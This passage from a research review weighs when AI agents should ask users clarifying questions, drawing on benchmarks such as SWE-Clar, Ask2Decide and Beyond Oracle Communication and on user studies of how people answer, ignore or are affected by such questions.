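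That defence works better for some gaps than for others. When a user asks about the Middle East, an agent may reasonably assume the usual list of countries. But no agent should be confident in guessing an exact time limit in milliseconds that a program needs and nobody has specified. HiL-Bench contains many gaps of the second kind, and models often failed to ask about those too. So the failure it measures is real, but the benchmark doesn't show how often users' requests contain such gaps.

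The tests also end when the agent submits its work, so d, the user's chance of noticing a mistake in time, is zero. For code or a chart that someone will look over, d is usually well above zero.

The planted gaps in HiL-Bench probably also make agents' questions look more precise than they would be in ordinary work. Each task has about four gaps, so even a poorly chosen question has a fair chance of asking about one. Many ordinary requests have no important gap, so a model that scores well on HiL-Bench could still annoy people whose requests are clear by asking them unnecessary questions.

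### Claude Code in ordinary use

There is less evidence about how agents behave with real users. The largest study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. On the most complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest. It also stopped more often than users interrupted it.

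This is some evidence against the idea that models go ahead even when they are unsure, since a model with no sense of its own uncertainty would have no reason to ask more questions on harder tasks. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode in which Claude plans before it edits anything, may cause some of the stops.

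The reasons Claude stopped support this caution. Only 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The most common reason, at 35%, was to offer a choice between approaches. This is a clarifying question if the answer depends on what the user wants, but not if the user has no preference and Claude could have picked one. Another 21% were to get test results or other diagnostic information, 12% to get passwords or access, and 11% to get approval. Clarifying questions therefore made up between 13% and 48% of the stops.

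The study doesn't record what each user really wanted, so it can't count the gaps that Claude missed, but the interruptions give a rough idea. New users interrupted Claude in about 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and 32% of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. Users therefore stepped in for this reason in roughly 2% to 3% of turns. A question could have prevented only some of these interruptions, because others corrected plain errors, but the figure also leaves out every wrong assumption that users noticed later or never noticed.

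In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude itself classified the actions and couldn't always tell a real one from a test. If the figure is about right, agents can safely guess on most individual steps, as long as someone notices the mistakes.

But a task may involve many steps. If each of 100 actions independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, 55% of tasks would include at least one irreversible action. The real share is probably lower, because such actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Nearly half of the sample came from software engineering, where programmers can undo most edits. Agents that handle bookings or customer emails may therefore face irreversible steps much more often.

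## How much answers improve the work, and when they must arrive

Asking is worthwhile only if the answers improve the work. Researchers can measure the improvement by giving an agent the same incomplete task with and without someone to ask, then giving it the complete instructions for comparison.

### Software for paying clients

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 100 software projects based on real jobs from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. Clients had paid at least $4,000 for each job. An agent receives an incomplete request and some files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. Once it decides it is ready, it must build the software without further contact. It passes a task only if the software passes every test.

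The researchers ran two of the cheaper models with no contact, with questions, and with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | Measure | No contact | After asking | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | tasks passed | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | requirements met | 37.5% | 82.7% | 93.2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | tasks passed | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | requirements met | 36.0% | 77.8% | 91.1% |

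Asking closed 62% of the gap in tasks passed between no contact and full requirements for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash.

The 6% and 5% probably overstate how badly guessing would work for a real client. The tests require each program to start, take input and return results in one particular way, and the agent may have to learn some of those details from the client. A program that does the right job can fail because it takes input in a different format, which a client could often fix in minutes. The share of requirements met is a slightly less strict measure, and it still more than doubled when the agents could ask.

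GPT-6 Astra passed 67% of tasks after asking questions, the highest rate among the nine models tested under the standard procedure. GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a fiftieth as much per task under that procedure, passed 75% when it had the full requirements. On jobs like these, a client may gain as much from writing down all the requirements as from paying for the best model.

The instructions told every agent to clarify missing details before building, so the scores mainly reflect how well agents ask when told to and don't test whether they would decide to ask. Even with that instruction, the agents had obtained complete statements of only 34% to 54% of the requirements missing from the request by the time they stopped asking, depending on the model. Their software met 78% to 89% of all the requirements, so they presumably worked out many of the others from partial answers and the files.

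Agents may also do better when it is obvious that something is missing. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) removed one or two details from tasks that agents could normally complete. With one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 60.5% of tasks without asking and 73.7% when it could ask. With two missing, it succeeded on 38.7% without asking and 80.6% when it could ask. When they could ask, four of the five models scored higher on tasks missing two details than on tasks missing one.

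Pu and colleagues suggest that asking helps more when a request has two gaps because the user has more to tell. That doesn't explain why the final score is higher. The two sets contained different tasks, which may explain some of the difference, but a request with two gaps is also harder to mistake for a complete one. Similarly, when the researchers replaced a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" instead of deleting it, agents often made a confident wrong assumption. They were more likely to notice the gap when the detail was simply missing.

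### Answers that never reach the result

*Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains. Its 189 tasks call for a formal specification, which states what a program must do in Lean, a language that a computer can check. An agent could ask up to three or up to ten questions, depending on the setup, of a simulated developer who had the correct specification. The agent then wrote a fuller description of the task, and a model translated it into Lean.

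Across eight comparisons, the share of correct specifications changed by between −4.2 and +6.3 percentage points, and no change was clearly different from zero. Raising the limit from three questions to ten increased the average number asked from about 2.6 to 7, but overall success stayed the same for two of the four model combinations and fell for the other two.

Part of the reason may be that nobody had removed anything from these task descriptions, and the models already got about 60% of the specifications right without asking. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 played every role with a limit of three questions, the answers led it to fix 24 wrong specifications but break 29 correct ones. Most of the new errors were in the part that says what the program's output must satisfy. The fuller description gave the model more to translate, and more of the translations failed to compile.

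Coding agents can also fail to use the answers they get. In *ICAE-Bench*, Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had agents build whole programs from vague requests and found that asking questions recovered only part of the benefit of a full specification. They attribute this mainly to agents failing to retain what they had learned and turn it into working code. Such an agent might do better to write the answers down and check the finished program against them than to ask more questions.

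The formula for the value of information assumes that the agent takes the best action once it has the answer. If the agent forgets the answer, or breaks something else while using it, the answer is worth less than the calculated value, but the questions take the user just as long.

### Stopping too soon

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) studies agents that turn plain-language requests into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A user might ask an agent to "rank the products", for example, without saying whether to rank them by price or by sales, or which end comes first. The main test set has 171 requests with an average of 3.6 such gaps each. The researchers kept only requests that their agent, Claude Opus 4.8, handled correctly when given all the missing details, so failures on this set come mostly from the gaps.

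When the agent chose how many questions to ask, it averaged 2.3 per request and got 74.3% right. When the researchers told it to ask a set number, accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten, so the agent had been stopping too soon. But it did worse when required to ask two questions than when it could choose, perhaps because choosing let it ask more about the requests that needed it.

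The quota of ten also produced many useless questions. Of the roughly 9.5 questions the agent asked per request, 2.9 were about things that didn't matter and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. The other 4.8 concerned real gaps, but there were only 3.6 gaps to ask about, so the agent must have asked about some of them more than once.

The researchers then told the agent to explore the database, list its questions and work through the list. It listed 4.1 questions on average and asked 3.3. After a few answers, it often became confident and started writing the query without deciding that the remaining questions were unnecessary. To prevent this, the researchers built PlanPool, which keeps the list outside the conversation. The agent can add or drop questions, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

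The last column below shows how many more questions each method took, compared with free choice, for every additional correct query.

| Method | Questions per request | Correct queries | Extra questions per extra correct query |
|---|---|---|---|
| free choice | 2.3 | 74.3% | – |
| list in the prompt | 3.3 | 79.5% | 19 |
| PlanPool | 4.2 | 81.3% | 27 |
| told to ask ten | about 9.5 | 88.9% | 49 |

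If each question takes the user 2 minutes, moving from free choice to PlanPool takes 54 minutes of answering for each extra correct query. Moving from PlanPool to the quota of ten takes 70 more questions, or about 2 hours 20 minutes, for each extra correct query. A company might accept that much answering for a query that decides how much stock to buy, but probably not for one that somebody will glance at and run again. On a second set of 225 requests, PlanPool and free choice both got 67.1% of queries right, although PlanPool asked 3.6 questions on average and free choice asked 2.0.

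Li, Gong and colleagues argue that correct queries are the wrong thing to count. With free choice, 40.4% of all requests in the main set ended in a correct query even though the agent had never asked about at least one of the gaps. They count these guesses as a weakness, since the same guess would fail a user who meant something slightly different. But on the first view, a guess that is usually right saves the user a question. We can't tell from the 40.4% alone which view fits, because it doesn't show how predictable the missing details were.

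### Facts that change the plan

An agent can ask many questions and still miss the facts that matter. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) measures this with Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans or assigning nurses. The agent's records are outdated or incomplete, and a simulated operator knows the facts they lack.

In one example, the agent plans shared rides for two vehicles. The records list vehicle 1 as free until 11:40, but today it has to be back by 10:00, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 has to be back by 10:40, which sounds just as important but doesn't change the best plan. The researchers call facts like the second one twins, and an agent that understands its own plan should ask about them less.

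To sort the facts, the researchers used optimisation software, which can find the best plan exactly for most of the tasks. They score a plan's loss from 0, for the best possible plan, to 1, for one that nobody could carry out. The regret of not knowing a fact is then

Regret = the smallest value, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact doesn't hold, loss if it does)

This is the loss from the safest plan in whichever case is worse for that plan. Unlike expected regret, it can be calculated without probabilities, and it is zero if one plan is best whether or not the fact holds.

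A task about blending sweets shows that a fact's effect on the outcome alone is a bad guide to whether an agent should ask about it. The true price of glucose syrup lowers the best achievable profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe unchanged, so an agent that doesn't know the price can still choose the best recipe. The true price of maltose changes the best recipe, so the agent should ask about it.

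| Model | Questions per task | Plan-changing facts learned | Twins learned | First plan infeasible | Final plan infeasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 52% | 41% | 58% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 39% | 32% | 79% | 44% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 43% | 38% | 81% | 44% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 3% | 0% | 98% | 58% |

When the models had every fact from the start, only 5% to 28% of their plans were infeasible, so most of the failures came from missing information. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked anything. The other three models asked regularly, but they learned plan-changing facts (39% to 52%) only slightly more often than twins (32% to 41%). On 17 of the larger tasks that difference disappeared: GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the plan-changing facts and 39% of the twins.

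Two features of the benchmark make the agents look worse than they are. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so an agent that asks "any other constraints?" learns nothing, although a real dispatcher would probably mention the van that has to be back early. Asking also has zero value in the twins partly because that value is measured in hindsight. Before asking, the agent can't know whether vehicle 2 is due back at 10:40, which is harmless, or at 9:30, which might ruin the plan, so the question may still have been worth asking.

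As in Howard's bidding problem, the value of a fact can also depend on which other facts the agent already knows. In the ride-sharing task, the rule that no passenger may travel for more than 25 minutes makes no difference to an agent that knows only the records, but it makes a difference of 0.141 in regret to an agent that knows everything else. For Vehicle 1's early return, the difference falls from 0.353 to 0.007. An agent that ranks its questions at the start and never revises the ranking may therefore ask the wrong ones.

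### How people reply to a wrong plan

After a first plan fails, the agent can revise it up to twice. Revising helped all four models, including the one that barely asked questions. But the benefit depends on what the user says when rejecting a plan, and real people say less than simulated users do.

Tang and colleagues had 19 people play the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the smaller tasks. The participants could see the hidden facts and could optionally check whether each plan would work. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or gave a hint without stating the fact that would fix it. A language model with an ordinary prompt left out the fact in only 7% of its replies. The researchers built a second simulator to imitate how people reply, and it left out the fact 48% of the time. The results in the table come from this second simulator.

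With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner, 32.9% of first plans were infeasible when people answered its questions, compared with 48.5% when the ordinary simulator did. Among final plans, 7.6% were infeasible with people and 6.1% with the simulator. The ordinary simulator may therefore make asking first look less useful than it is, and acting first look slightly more useful. The evidence is thin, because the comparison includes only 79 sessions with people and 66 with the simulator, and the rates for final plans differ by only 1.5 percentage points.

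The user's replies still matter if the agent acts first and lets the user correct it. In the earlier formula, each correction takes a fixed time, r. But if the user says only "that won't work", the agent has to guess again or ask what is wrong, and r has to include the time that takes.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested timing by controlling when the agent received missing information. The researchers took 84 of the incomplete tasks from Pu and colleagues, turned off the agent's tool for asking questions, and supplied the missing detail partway through each task in a message such as "By the way, I should have mentioned: the target format is CSV, not JSON."

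The message arrived after the model had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% as many actions as it typically needed with complete instructions. The missing detail was sometimes the goal (what to produce) and sometimes an input, such as which file to use. The table covers two of the three benchmarks, MCP-Atlas (short tasks that use a variety of software tools) and SWE-Bench Pro (code repairs), and gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

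| Missing detail | Never told | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Told at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 40% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 80% |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 33% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 57% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 46% | 86% | 81% | 67% | 81% | 71% | 83% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 63% | 100% | 92% | 79% | 79% | 75% | 83% |

On MCP-Atlas, where tasks take 6 to 20 actions, learning the goal 10% of the way through (at the first or second action) was nearly as good as knowing it from the start. Most of the benefit was gone by the 30% mark.

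The figures only weakly support Gulati and colleagues' conclusion that inputs stay useful for longer, until about halfway. Supplying an input at 10% raised success by 13 points, while supplying it at 30% or 50% raised success by 3. An input had therefore lost about three-quarters of its benefit by the 30% mark, much as the goal had. Each figure covers 28 combinations of task and model, so 3 points is about one success.

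Late answers hurt on some tasks but not others, although according to the paper's summary, an answer after the halfway point leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The harm occurred when the answer supplied inputs on MCP-Atlas, and it was clearest at 90%. On the code repairs, an agent that learned the goal at 90% still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% if it never learned it.

The researchers explain the decline with a simple bound:

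Value at time t ≤ value at the start × (1 − C(t))

Here C(t) is the share of the agent's actions so far that depended on the missing detail. If 30 of the first 40 actions depended on it, at most a quarter of the value is left. The bound assumes that the agent can't undo those actions. But an agent can usually undo a change to the wrong function, which may be why late answers still helped with code. A few of the code repairs were also so short that all five messages arrived at the same moment, which makes the decline look gentler than it was.

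The third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, simulates office work. Agents succeeded on at most 29% of its tasks even with complete instructions, and it made no measurable difference when they received information about the goal.

This weakens another of the paper's findings, that none of the three models it observed asks at the best time. Gulati and colleagues watched 300 sessions in which models could ask whenever they liked, but all of them used tasks from TheAgentCompany, where the study couldn't find a best time to ask about goals. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The two models that asked did so late, but it isn't clear that this did much harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 11% of its sessions and GPT-5.2 in 3%, although GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier.

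### Asking first or asking along the way

Li, Wang and colleagues found that on their Upwork tasks, asking before any coding worked much better than mixing questions with coding. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 49% of tasks when it asked first and 26% when it could ask throughout, and GLM-5.3 Flash passed 39% and 13%. This is surprising, because an agent that can ask throughout could also ask everything at the start.

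The researchers suspect that the agents mixed up old assumptions with newer answers as they revised their code. Agents may also put questions off when they can ask later, then never ask them, as the SQL agent did with its own list. The agents that could keep asking understood the requirements less well at the end, which fits both explanations.

Other evidence suggests that piecing requirements together over a conversation is hard in itself. *SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 75 programming tasks in which a simulated user started with a vague request and added requirements while reviewing the work. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 26.7% of the tasks this way, compared with 50.7% when it had full instructions, and GPT-5.5 solved 24.7%, compared with 48.0%. When the simulated user gave the requirements if asked, both models still solved only 29.3%. Forgotten requirements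 made up about a third of the causes identified in failed runs.

Asking first is limited because many gaps surface only during the work, as HiL-Bench showed with its databases. But an agent can look around before it asks and still ask before it builds anything. In SWE-Clar, the agents could read the client's files before and between questions. PlanPool had the agent explore the database before it wrote its list, and the agent still changed the list for more than a third of the requests in the main set, nearly always by adding to it. An agent should therefore ask after it has looked around but before it builds anything that depends on the answers.

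An assistant can also ask questions while the user is still writing the request. *Interactive Prompting Assistant* (Le, Le-Anh and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that asks about likely omissions as the user types. When the tool was added to a later round of questions, the share of planted gaps that simulated authors addressed rose by 4.5 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from having two rounds of questions instead of one. Most of it was in requirements that the simulated authors had left out, which suggests that the tool works mainly as a reminder.

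Asking before building suits new software for a client who already knows what they want, because early choices affect the rest of the work and the client may be hard to reach later. In the Upwork conversations behind SWE-Clar, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange. Asking first also suits short tasks that depend on choosing the right goal, like those in MCP-Atlas. An agent with several questions at that stage should probably ask them together. *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of how coding agents clarify ambiguous instructions, found that asking one at a time was inefficient.

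Asking questions during the work suits repairs to an existing program or database, where the agent has to investigate before it can tell what information is missing and can undo most of its edits. It also suits work that users can't describe until they see a version of it. Raghavendra and colleagues point to records of real coding sessions in which developers gave brief, vague instructions and filled in the details when they reviewed the result. If an agent had questioned these developers at length beforehand, they would later have changed some of their answers.

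Scheduling and routing tasks fall in between. The agent can't tell which facts matter until it has a plan, but drafting one takes only computing time. It can then check which vehicles or nurses the draft depends on most, and ask about those before anyone sets off.

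## What questions cost the person who answers them

The Newport example assumed that answering a question takes 2 minutes. Researchers who build agents often make a similar assumption. Dong and colleagues, for example, gave every question the same cost. But a question can burden the user in several ways. The user has to read and answer it, which may interrupt other work and delay the task. Too many questions may exhaust the user's patience. A question can also affect how carefully the user checks the result.

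### Reading and answering

A simple question takes a few seconds to answer. Zou, Kanoulas and Liu (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Clarifying Question-Based Systems*, had 53 people read about a product and then help a search system find it. The system asked whether particular terms were relevant to the product, and participants answered "yes", "no" or "not sure", taking 7.1 seconds per question on average (median 5). If a question took 7 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the agent buying the Newport ticket should ask whenever it had more than about a 0.1% chance of being wrong.

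Most real questions take more effort to answer than that. These participants were already at the screen waiting for the next question, and had just read the product description. Even so, 17% of their answers were wrong and another 10% were "not sure". The "not sure" answers took the longest, averaging 10.8 seconds.

Wrong answers can lead to more questions. For the first group, the system ignored participants' mistakes and always used the correct answer. A second group of 48 people used a version that relied on their actual answers, 12% of which were wrong. They answered 21 questions per product on average, compared with 11 in the first group. Each answer took slightly less time, but the total time spent answering rose from about 80 seconds per product to 130. Most of the wrong answers were to a few questions, so rewording or dropping those could have saved users a lot of time.

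Replies can also be correct but unhelpful, as when people in the Ask2Decide sessions rejected a wrong plan without stating the fact that would fix it.

### Which questions people answer

Search engines can test clarifying questions on a huge scale because users are free to ignore them. *Analyzing and Learning from User Interactions for Search Clarification* (2020) examined 74.6 million displays of such questions in Microsoft's Bing. Specific questions, such as "who are you shopping for?", drew far more clicks than general ones. Once a question had more than two clickable answers, adding more made little difference.

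Clicks show that people are willing to answer a question, but not that the question was necessary. When Bing asked which version of Windows people were looking for, "Windows 10" got over ten times as many clicks as the other versions. Bing could have defaulted to Windows 10, told people so, and let the few who wanted another version correct it.

Questions with clickable options are quick to answer, but the options can leave out what the user wants. Suppose a user has a client meeting in Newport on the Isle of Wight, but the assistant offers only the Newports in Wales and Essex. The user then can't give the right answer. A text box for other answers would fix this and take almost no time to read.

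Users may not notice a question in a chat. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four studies in which people asked chatbots about their own health concerns. In the first, the chatbot gave an immediate answer and then asked for details, and 9 of 10 participants answered at least one question. In the second, the chatbot's answers were longer and its questions sometimes appeared in the middle, and only 1 of 10 answered any directly. Some participants hadn't noticed the questions, and one took them to be rhetorical.

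Sayres and colleagues then tried putting the questions in one column and the answer in another. Of the participants who compared the layouts, six preferred two columns and four preferred a single column, which they found less confusing. Either layout can work if the questions are easy to find. The researchers also cite earlier work showing that a question that asks two things at once is hard to answer concisely. An assistant that needs several details should therefore probably list them separately, even in one message.

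### Interruptions and waiting

Whether a message is welcome or annoying can depend on when it arrives. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) followed 15 professional programmers for five days while an assistant offered unrequested help with their code. The programmers could accept, dismiss or ignore each offer.

| When the assistant offered help | Offers | Taken up | Dismissed |
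|---|---|---|---|
| after the programmer committed finished changes | 155 | 52% | not stated |
| after an ambiguous request | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| after the programmer rejected an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

The offers after ambiguous requests were the closest to clarifying questions, though they were still suggestions. One programmer was surprised that "simplify" hadn't told the assistant enough. Another said that the offers after a rejected edit felt "like advertisement". The results fit the common advice to interrupt people between tasks, but they don't isolate the effect of timing, because the assistant also offered a different kind of help in each of the three situations.

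*Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) found a similar range of reactions to 398 occasions when a coding assistant stepped in without being asked. Programmers engaged with it on 53% of these occasions, ignored or missed it on 35%, and had their work disrupted on 12%. An interruption that someone ignores takes almost no time, but one that breaks their concentration may take several minutes, so the average time lost doesn't show this variation.

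None of these percentages can be converted into minutes, but Kuo and colleagues found that programmers took 45 seconds to respond to a suggestion in the chat when the assistant had started the exchange and 101 seconds when the programmer had. Programmers may start chats about harder problems, so the difference doesn't show that interruptions save time. The measurements also leave out the time programmers needed to get back into what they were doing before.

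A question can also delay the task. If the user doesn't notice it for three hours, the task may wait that long for an answer that takes 7 seconds, though an agent with other work to do may lose no time. People don't always object to questions that arrive late. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of conversational search systems, reports that people who post on sites such as StackExchange are very likely to answer later questions about what they meant.

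In the first health study, 8 of 10 participants preferred a chatbot that asked at least four questions before answering to one that answered immediately. One said it was more like talking to a doctor. But the participants were trying to find the cause of their symptoms during an hour-long research session. Someone checking a train time would probably be less patient.

### When people stop answering

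In the product search, participants could stop whenever they liked. When the system always used the correct answers, 77% said they stopped because they had found the product and 14% because they were tired of answering. When it used the answers participants actually gave, only 38% said they stopped because they had found the product, 34% because they were tired of answering, and 22% because the questions were irrelevant.

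People's patience may therefore depend on whether the questions seem to help. The second group also had to answer nearly twice as many questions, so Zou and colleagues can't separate frustration from tiredness. Both groups were paid, and might have given up sooner if they had been shopping for themselves.

The largest of the health studies suggests that good questions can make a longer conversation feel more efficient. Each of its 130 participants used both an ordinary version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a version trained to ask about their situation. Conversations with the questioning version averaged 4.5 turns, compared with 3.7 for the ordinary one, yet participants were more satisfied with how efficiently it gave them useful information. When they compared the two directly, they found the questioning version more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about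 which to use next time. The two versions also had different screen layouts, which may explain some of these results.

### Users who refuse or change their minds

*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which simulated users run out of patience. The tasks involve online shopping and customer service for a shop and an airline. The user's first message may omit a detail, contain a false assumption or be ambiguous. A typical user starts with 10 points of patience and loses 2 for each question and 4 for each proposal they reject. Searches and other tool use don't reduce patience. If the user doesn't have enough patience left for another question, the agent has to submit its best guess.

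The researchers chose these penalties rather than measuring them. Counting patience alone, a question that loses 2 points is worth asking only if it prevents a rejection that was more than 50% likely. The threshold for the Newport ticket was 2%, because a mistake there wasted fifty times as much time as a question. An agent tuned to this benchmark could therefore learn to ask too few questions when mistakes are serious.

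The simulated users differ in patience and in willingness to answer. "Avoidant" users start with 8 points of patience and refuse half of the questions they could answer, though they always answer if the agent immediately repeats the question. Each detail therefore takes 1.5 questions on average, or 3 points, so the agent can get fewer than three details before the user's patience runs out. With a "rational" user, who starts with 10 points and never refuses, it can get five.

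Users can also change their minds without saying so, sometimes because a question made them reconsider, and their earlier answers are then out of date. Prompting them to reconsider isn't always a drawback, because a real user who does so early may avoid rejecting the finished work later. The benchmark is easier than real life in that its users' answers can be incomplete or go out of date but aren't false. In the product search, 12% to 17% of people's answers were wrong.

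Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that never asks questions with seven published methods for choosing questions. The table gives average scores out of 100 for four of the seven methods when the user is rational and may change their mind.

| Method | Shopping | Shop's customer service | Airline's customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| asks whatever it likes | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
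| picks the question with the most information gain | 56.0 | 70.2 | 59.0 |
| weighs the benefit of asking against its cost | 53.2 | 65.8 | 56.9 |
| maps the request and asks about the part that matters most | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |

Asking helped much more in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings, than in shopping. None of the seven elaborate methods beat letting the model ask questions freely by more than 4 points. The method that weighs the benefits of asking against the drawbacks, as the first view recommends, did worse than free questioning on two of the three sets of tasks. The problem may be its estimates rather than the principle.

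Users also lost patience with the agent that never asked questions, because it made proposals they rejected. On the shopping tasks, it finished with 4.5 of the 10 patience points left, compared with 2.4 for the agent that asked freely.

When users could change their minds, all agents scored lower, but asking became slightly more useful. In the shop's customer service tasks, the agent that asked freely beat the one that never asked by 13 points when users kept their original intent and by 18 when they could change it. The type of user mattered even more. On the same tasks, the agent that asked freely scored 77 with "dependent" users, who are patient and volunteer details, and 41 with avoidant ones.

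The researchers also examined 16,596 real sessions with a deployed agent. Of the sessions on which two judges agreed, 23.7% showed some mismatch between what the user asked for and what they wanted. These sessions support the benchmark's choice of misunderstandings, but they don't show that real users lose patience at the rate it assumes.

### Less careful checking

Questions can also affect what people do with the assistant's answer. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 180 people recruited online. Half used an assistant that asked two clarifying questions before answering, and the other half used one that answered immediately.

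Each participant worked through three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock and getting it installed. A brief beside the chat listed one firm requirement for each of the decision's three parts, such as having the lock installed within a week. The brief also left open one preference in each part, such as whether to install the lock yourself. The assistant asked about two of these three preferences and offered two options for each.

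The study's software assembled each of the assistant's answers from prewritten paragraphs, one for each part of the decision. Language models had written the paragraphs, and two researchers had checked every one. Each participant saw one answer that met every requirement and two that each broke one requirement. In one faulty answer, the assistant recommended that the user install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but the mounting bracket would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could catch these errors by comparing the answer with the brief. For each answer, they either accepted it unchanged or marked the paragraphs they wanted changed and wrote what they would ask for.

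People who had been asked questions accepted 52% of the faulty answers unchanged, compared with 39% for people who hadn't. A gap this large would be unlikely if the questions had no effect (p = 0.034). But the people who had been asked also accepted more of the correct answers, 76% compared with 61%. Acceptance rose by about the same amount in both cases, so these figures alone don't show that people became worse at telling good answers from bad. Part of the increase was probably justified, because the assistant matched its answers to the preferences people had given, but chose preferences at random for people it hadn't asked.

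Two direct measures of missed errors are inconclusive. Participants who had been asked questions kept the faulty paragraph in 66% of cases, compared with 57% for the others. They correctly described the error in 30% of cases, compared with 38% for the others. If questions had no effect, differences at least this large would occur by chance about 12% and 14% of the time, respectively.

The stronger evidence comes from participants who had answered questions. The researchers compared these participants' errors in the part of the decision the assistant had asked about with their errors in the part it hadn't.

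| Response to a faulty answer | No questions asked | Error in a part not asked about | Error in a part asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| accepted it unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| kept the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| described the error | 38% | 37% | 23% |

The differences between the last two columns are all statistically significant. People's scrutiny dropped mainly in the parts they had discussed with the assistant. When the error was in a part the assistant hadn't asked about, they did about as well as people who had answered no questions. Approval fatigue builds up over many requests, but here two questions per decision were enough to reduce scrutiny.

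Zheng and colleagues suggest two main explanations for why people who answered questions missed more errors. Answering a question may make people feel that the subject is settled, including requirements the question never touched. Or people may read a paragraph less critically because it matches what they just said they wanted. The experiment can't separate these explanations because every answer also shaped the paragraph. A further study could infer people's preferences from their past choices and tailor the paragraph without asking questions. If people still missed more errors, the match would be the cause. The topic may also have been more familiar, which could explain why people read faster but not why they felt less need to double-check.

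Participants who had been asked questions spent about 46 seconds less reading and evaluating each answer. Answering two multiple-choice questions may have taken them less time than that, in which case the questions saved time overall. These participants were also more satisfied and felt better understood, so someone who measured only time and satisfaction would find no downside to the questions.

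In the Newport example, suppose the user has confirmed that they want Wales, but there is a 10% chance that the ticket is for the wrong day. That mistake wastes 100 minutes if the user misses it and 8 if they notice it. If the question lowers their chance of noticing by 14 percentage points, as in the last row of the table, it wastes an average of 0.1 × 0.14 × 92 = 1.3 minutes on top of the 2 minutes it already takes. The researchers recommend that assistants do extra checks on whatever they have asked about. The agent could compare the date on the ticket with the one in the user's calendar before paying.

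The effect could be much larger or smaller in ordinary use. Two-thirds of the answers in the experiment contained an error, and no participant was going to use the lock they chose. People might check more carefully when spending their own money, but less carefully when they rarely see errors.

### One cost for every question

A more realistic cost would have separate terms for each of these effects:

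Cost of asking = s + n × t + w + j

Here, s is the time the user needs to break off and later resume their work, n is the number of questions in the message, and t is the time to read and answer each one. The delay to the task is w, and j is the expected loss from less careful checking. The studies provide a reasonable estimate of t for simple questions and some evidence that j is above zero, but much less evidence about s and w.

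Suppose a user needs 3 minutes to resume work after an interruption and 10 seconds to answer each question. Five questions in one message take 3 minutes 50 seconds, while the same five sent separately take 15 minutes 50 seconds. If the user is already chatting with the assistant, resuming takes almost no time, and all five take under a minute. Counting each question as a fixed 2 minutes gives 10 minutes in every case. An agent trained on that estimate would ask too little in conversation and interrupt too often during long tasks.

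A user can skip a question on a page of search results, but *Conversational Information Seeking* notes that they may not be able to when the assistant communicates only by speech. A pointless question is more of a burden if the user has to listen to it. Users also differ in how much they want to be asked. In the second health study, six people preferred the chatbot that asked about their situation, while three preferred the ordinary one. Those three mostly wanted a comprehensive answer and had conversations of only one or two turns.

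For many high-stakes decisions, it is still good enough to assume that every question takes the user the same amount of time. If a mistake wastes 100 minutes, increasing the time per question from 1 minute to 4 raises the break-even chance of being wrong from 1% to 4%, which changes few decisions. If a mistake wastes only 5 minutes, the same increase raises it from 20% to 80%, and the agent should almost never ask. The agent therefore needs the most careful estimate of this time in small, everyday tasks, where it could learn from whether the user tends to answer its questions or skip them.

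## Estimating the value of a question while the model is running

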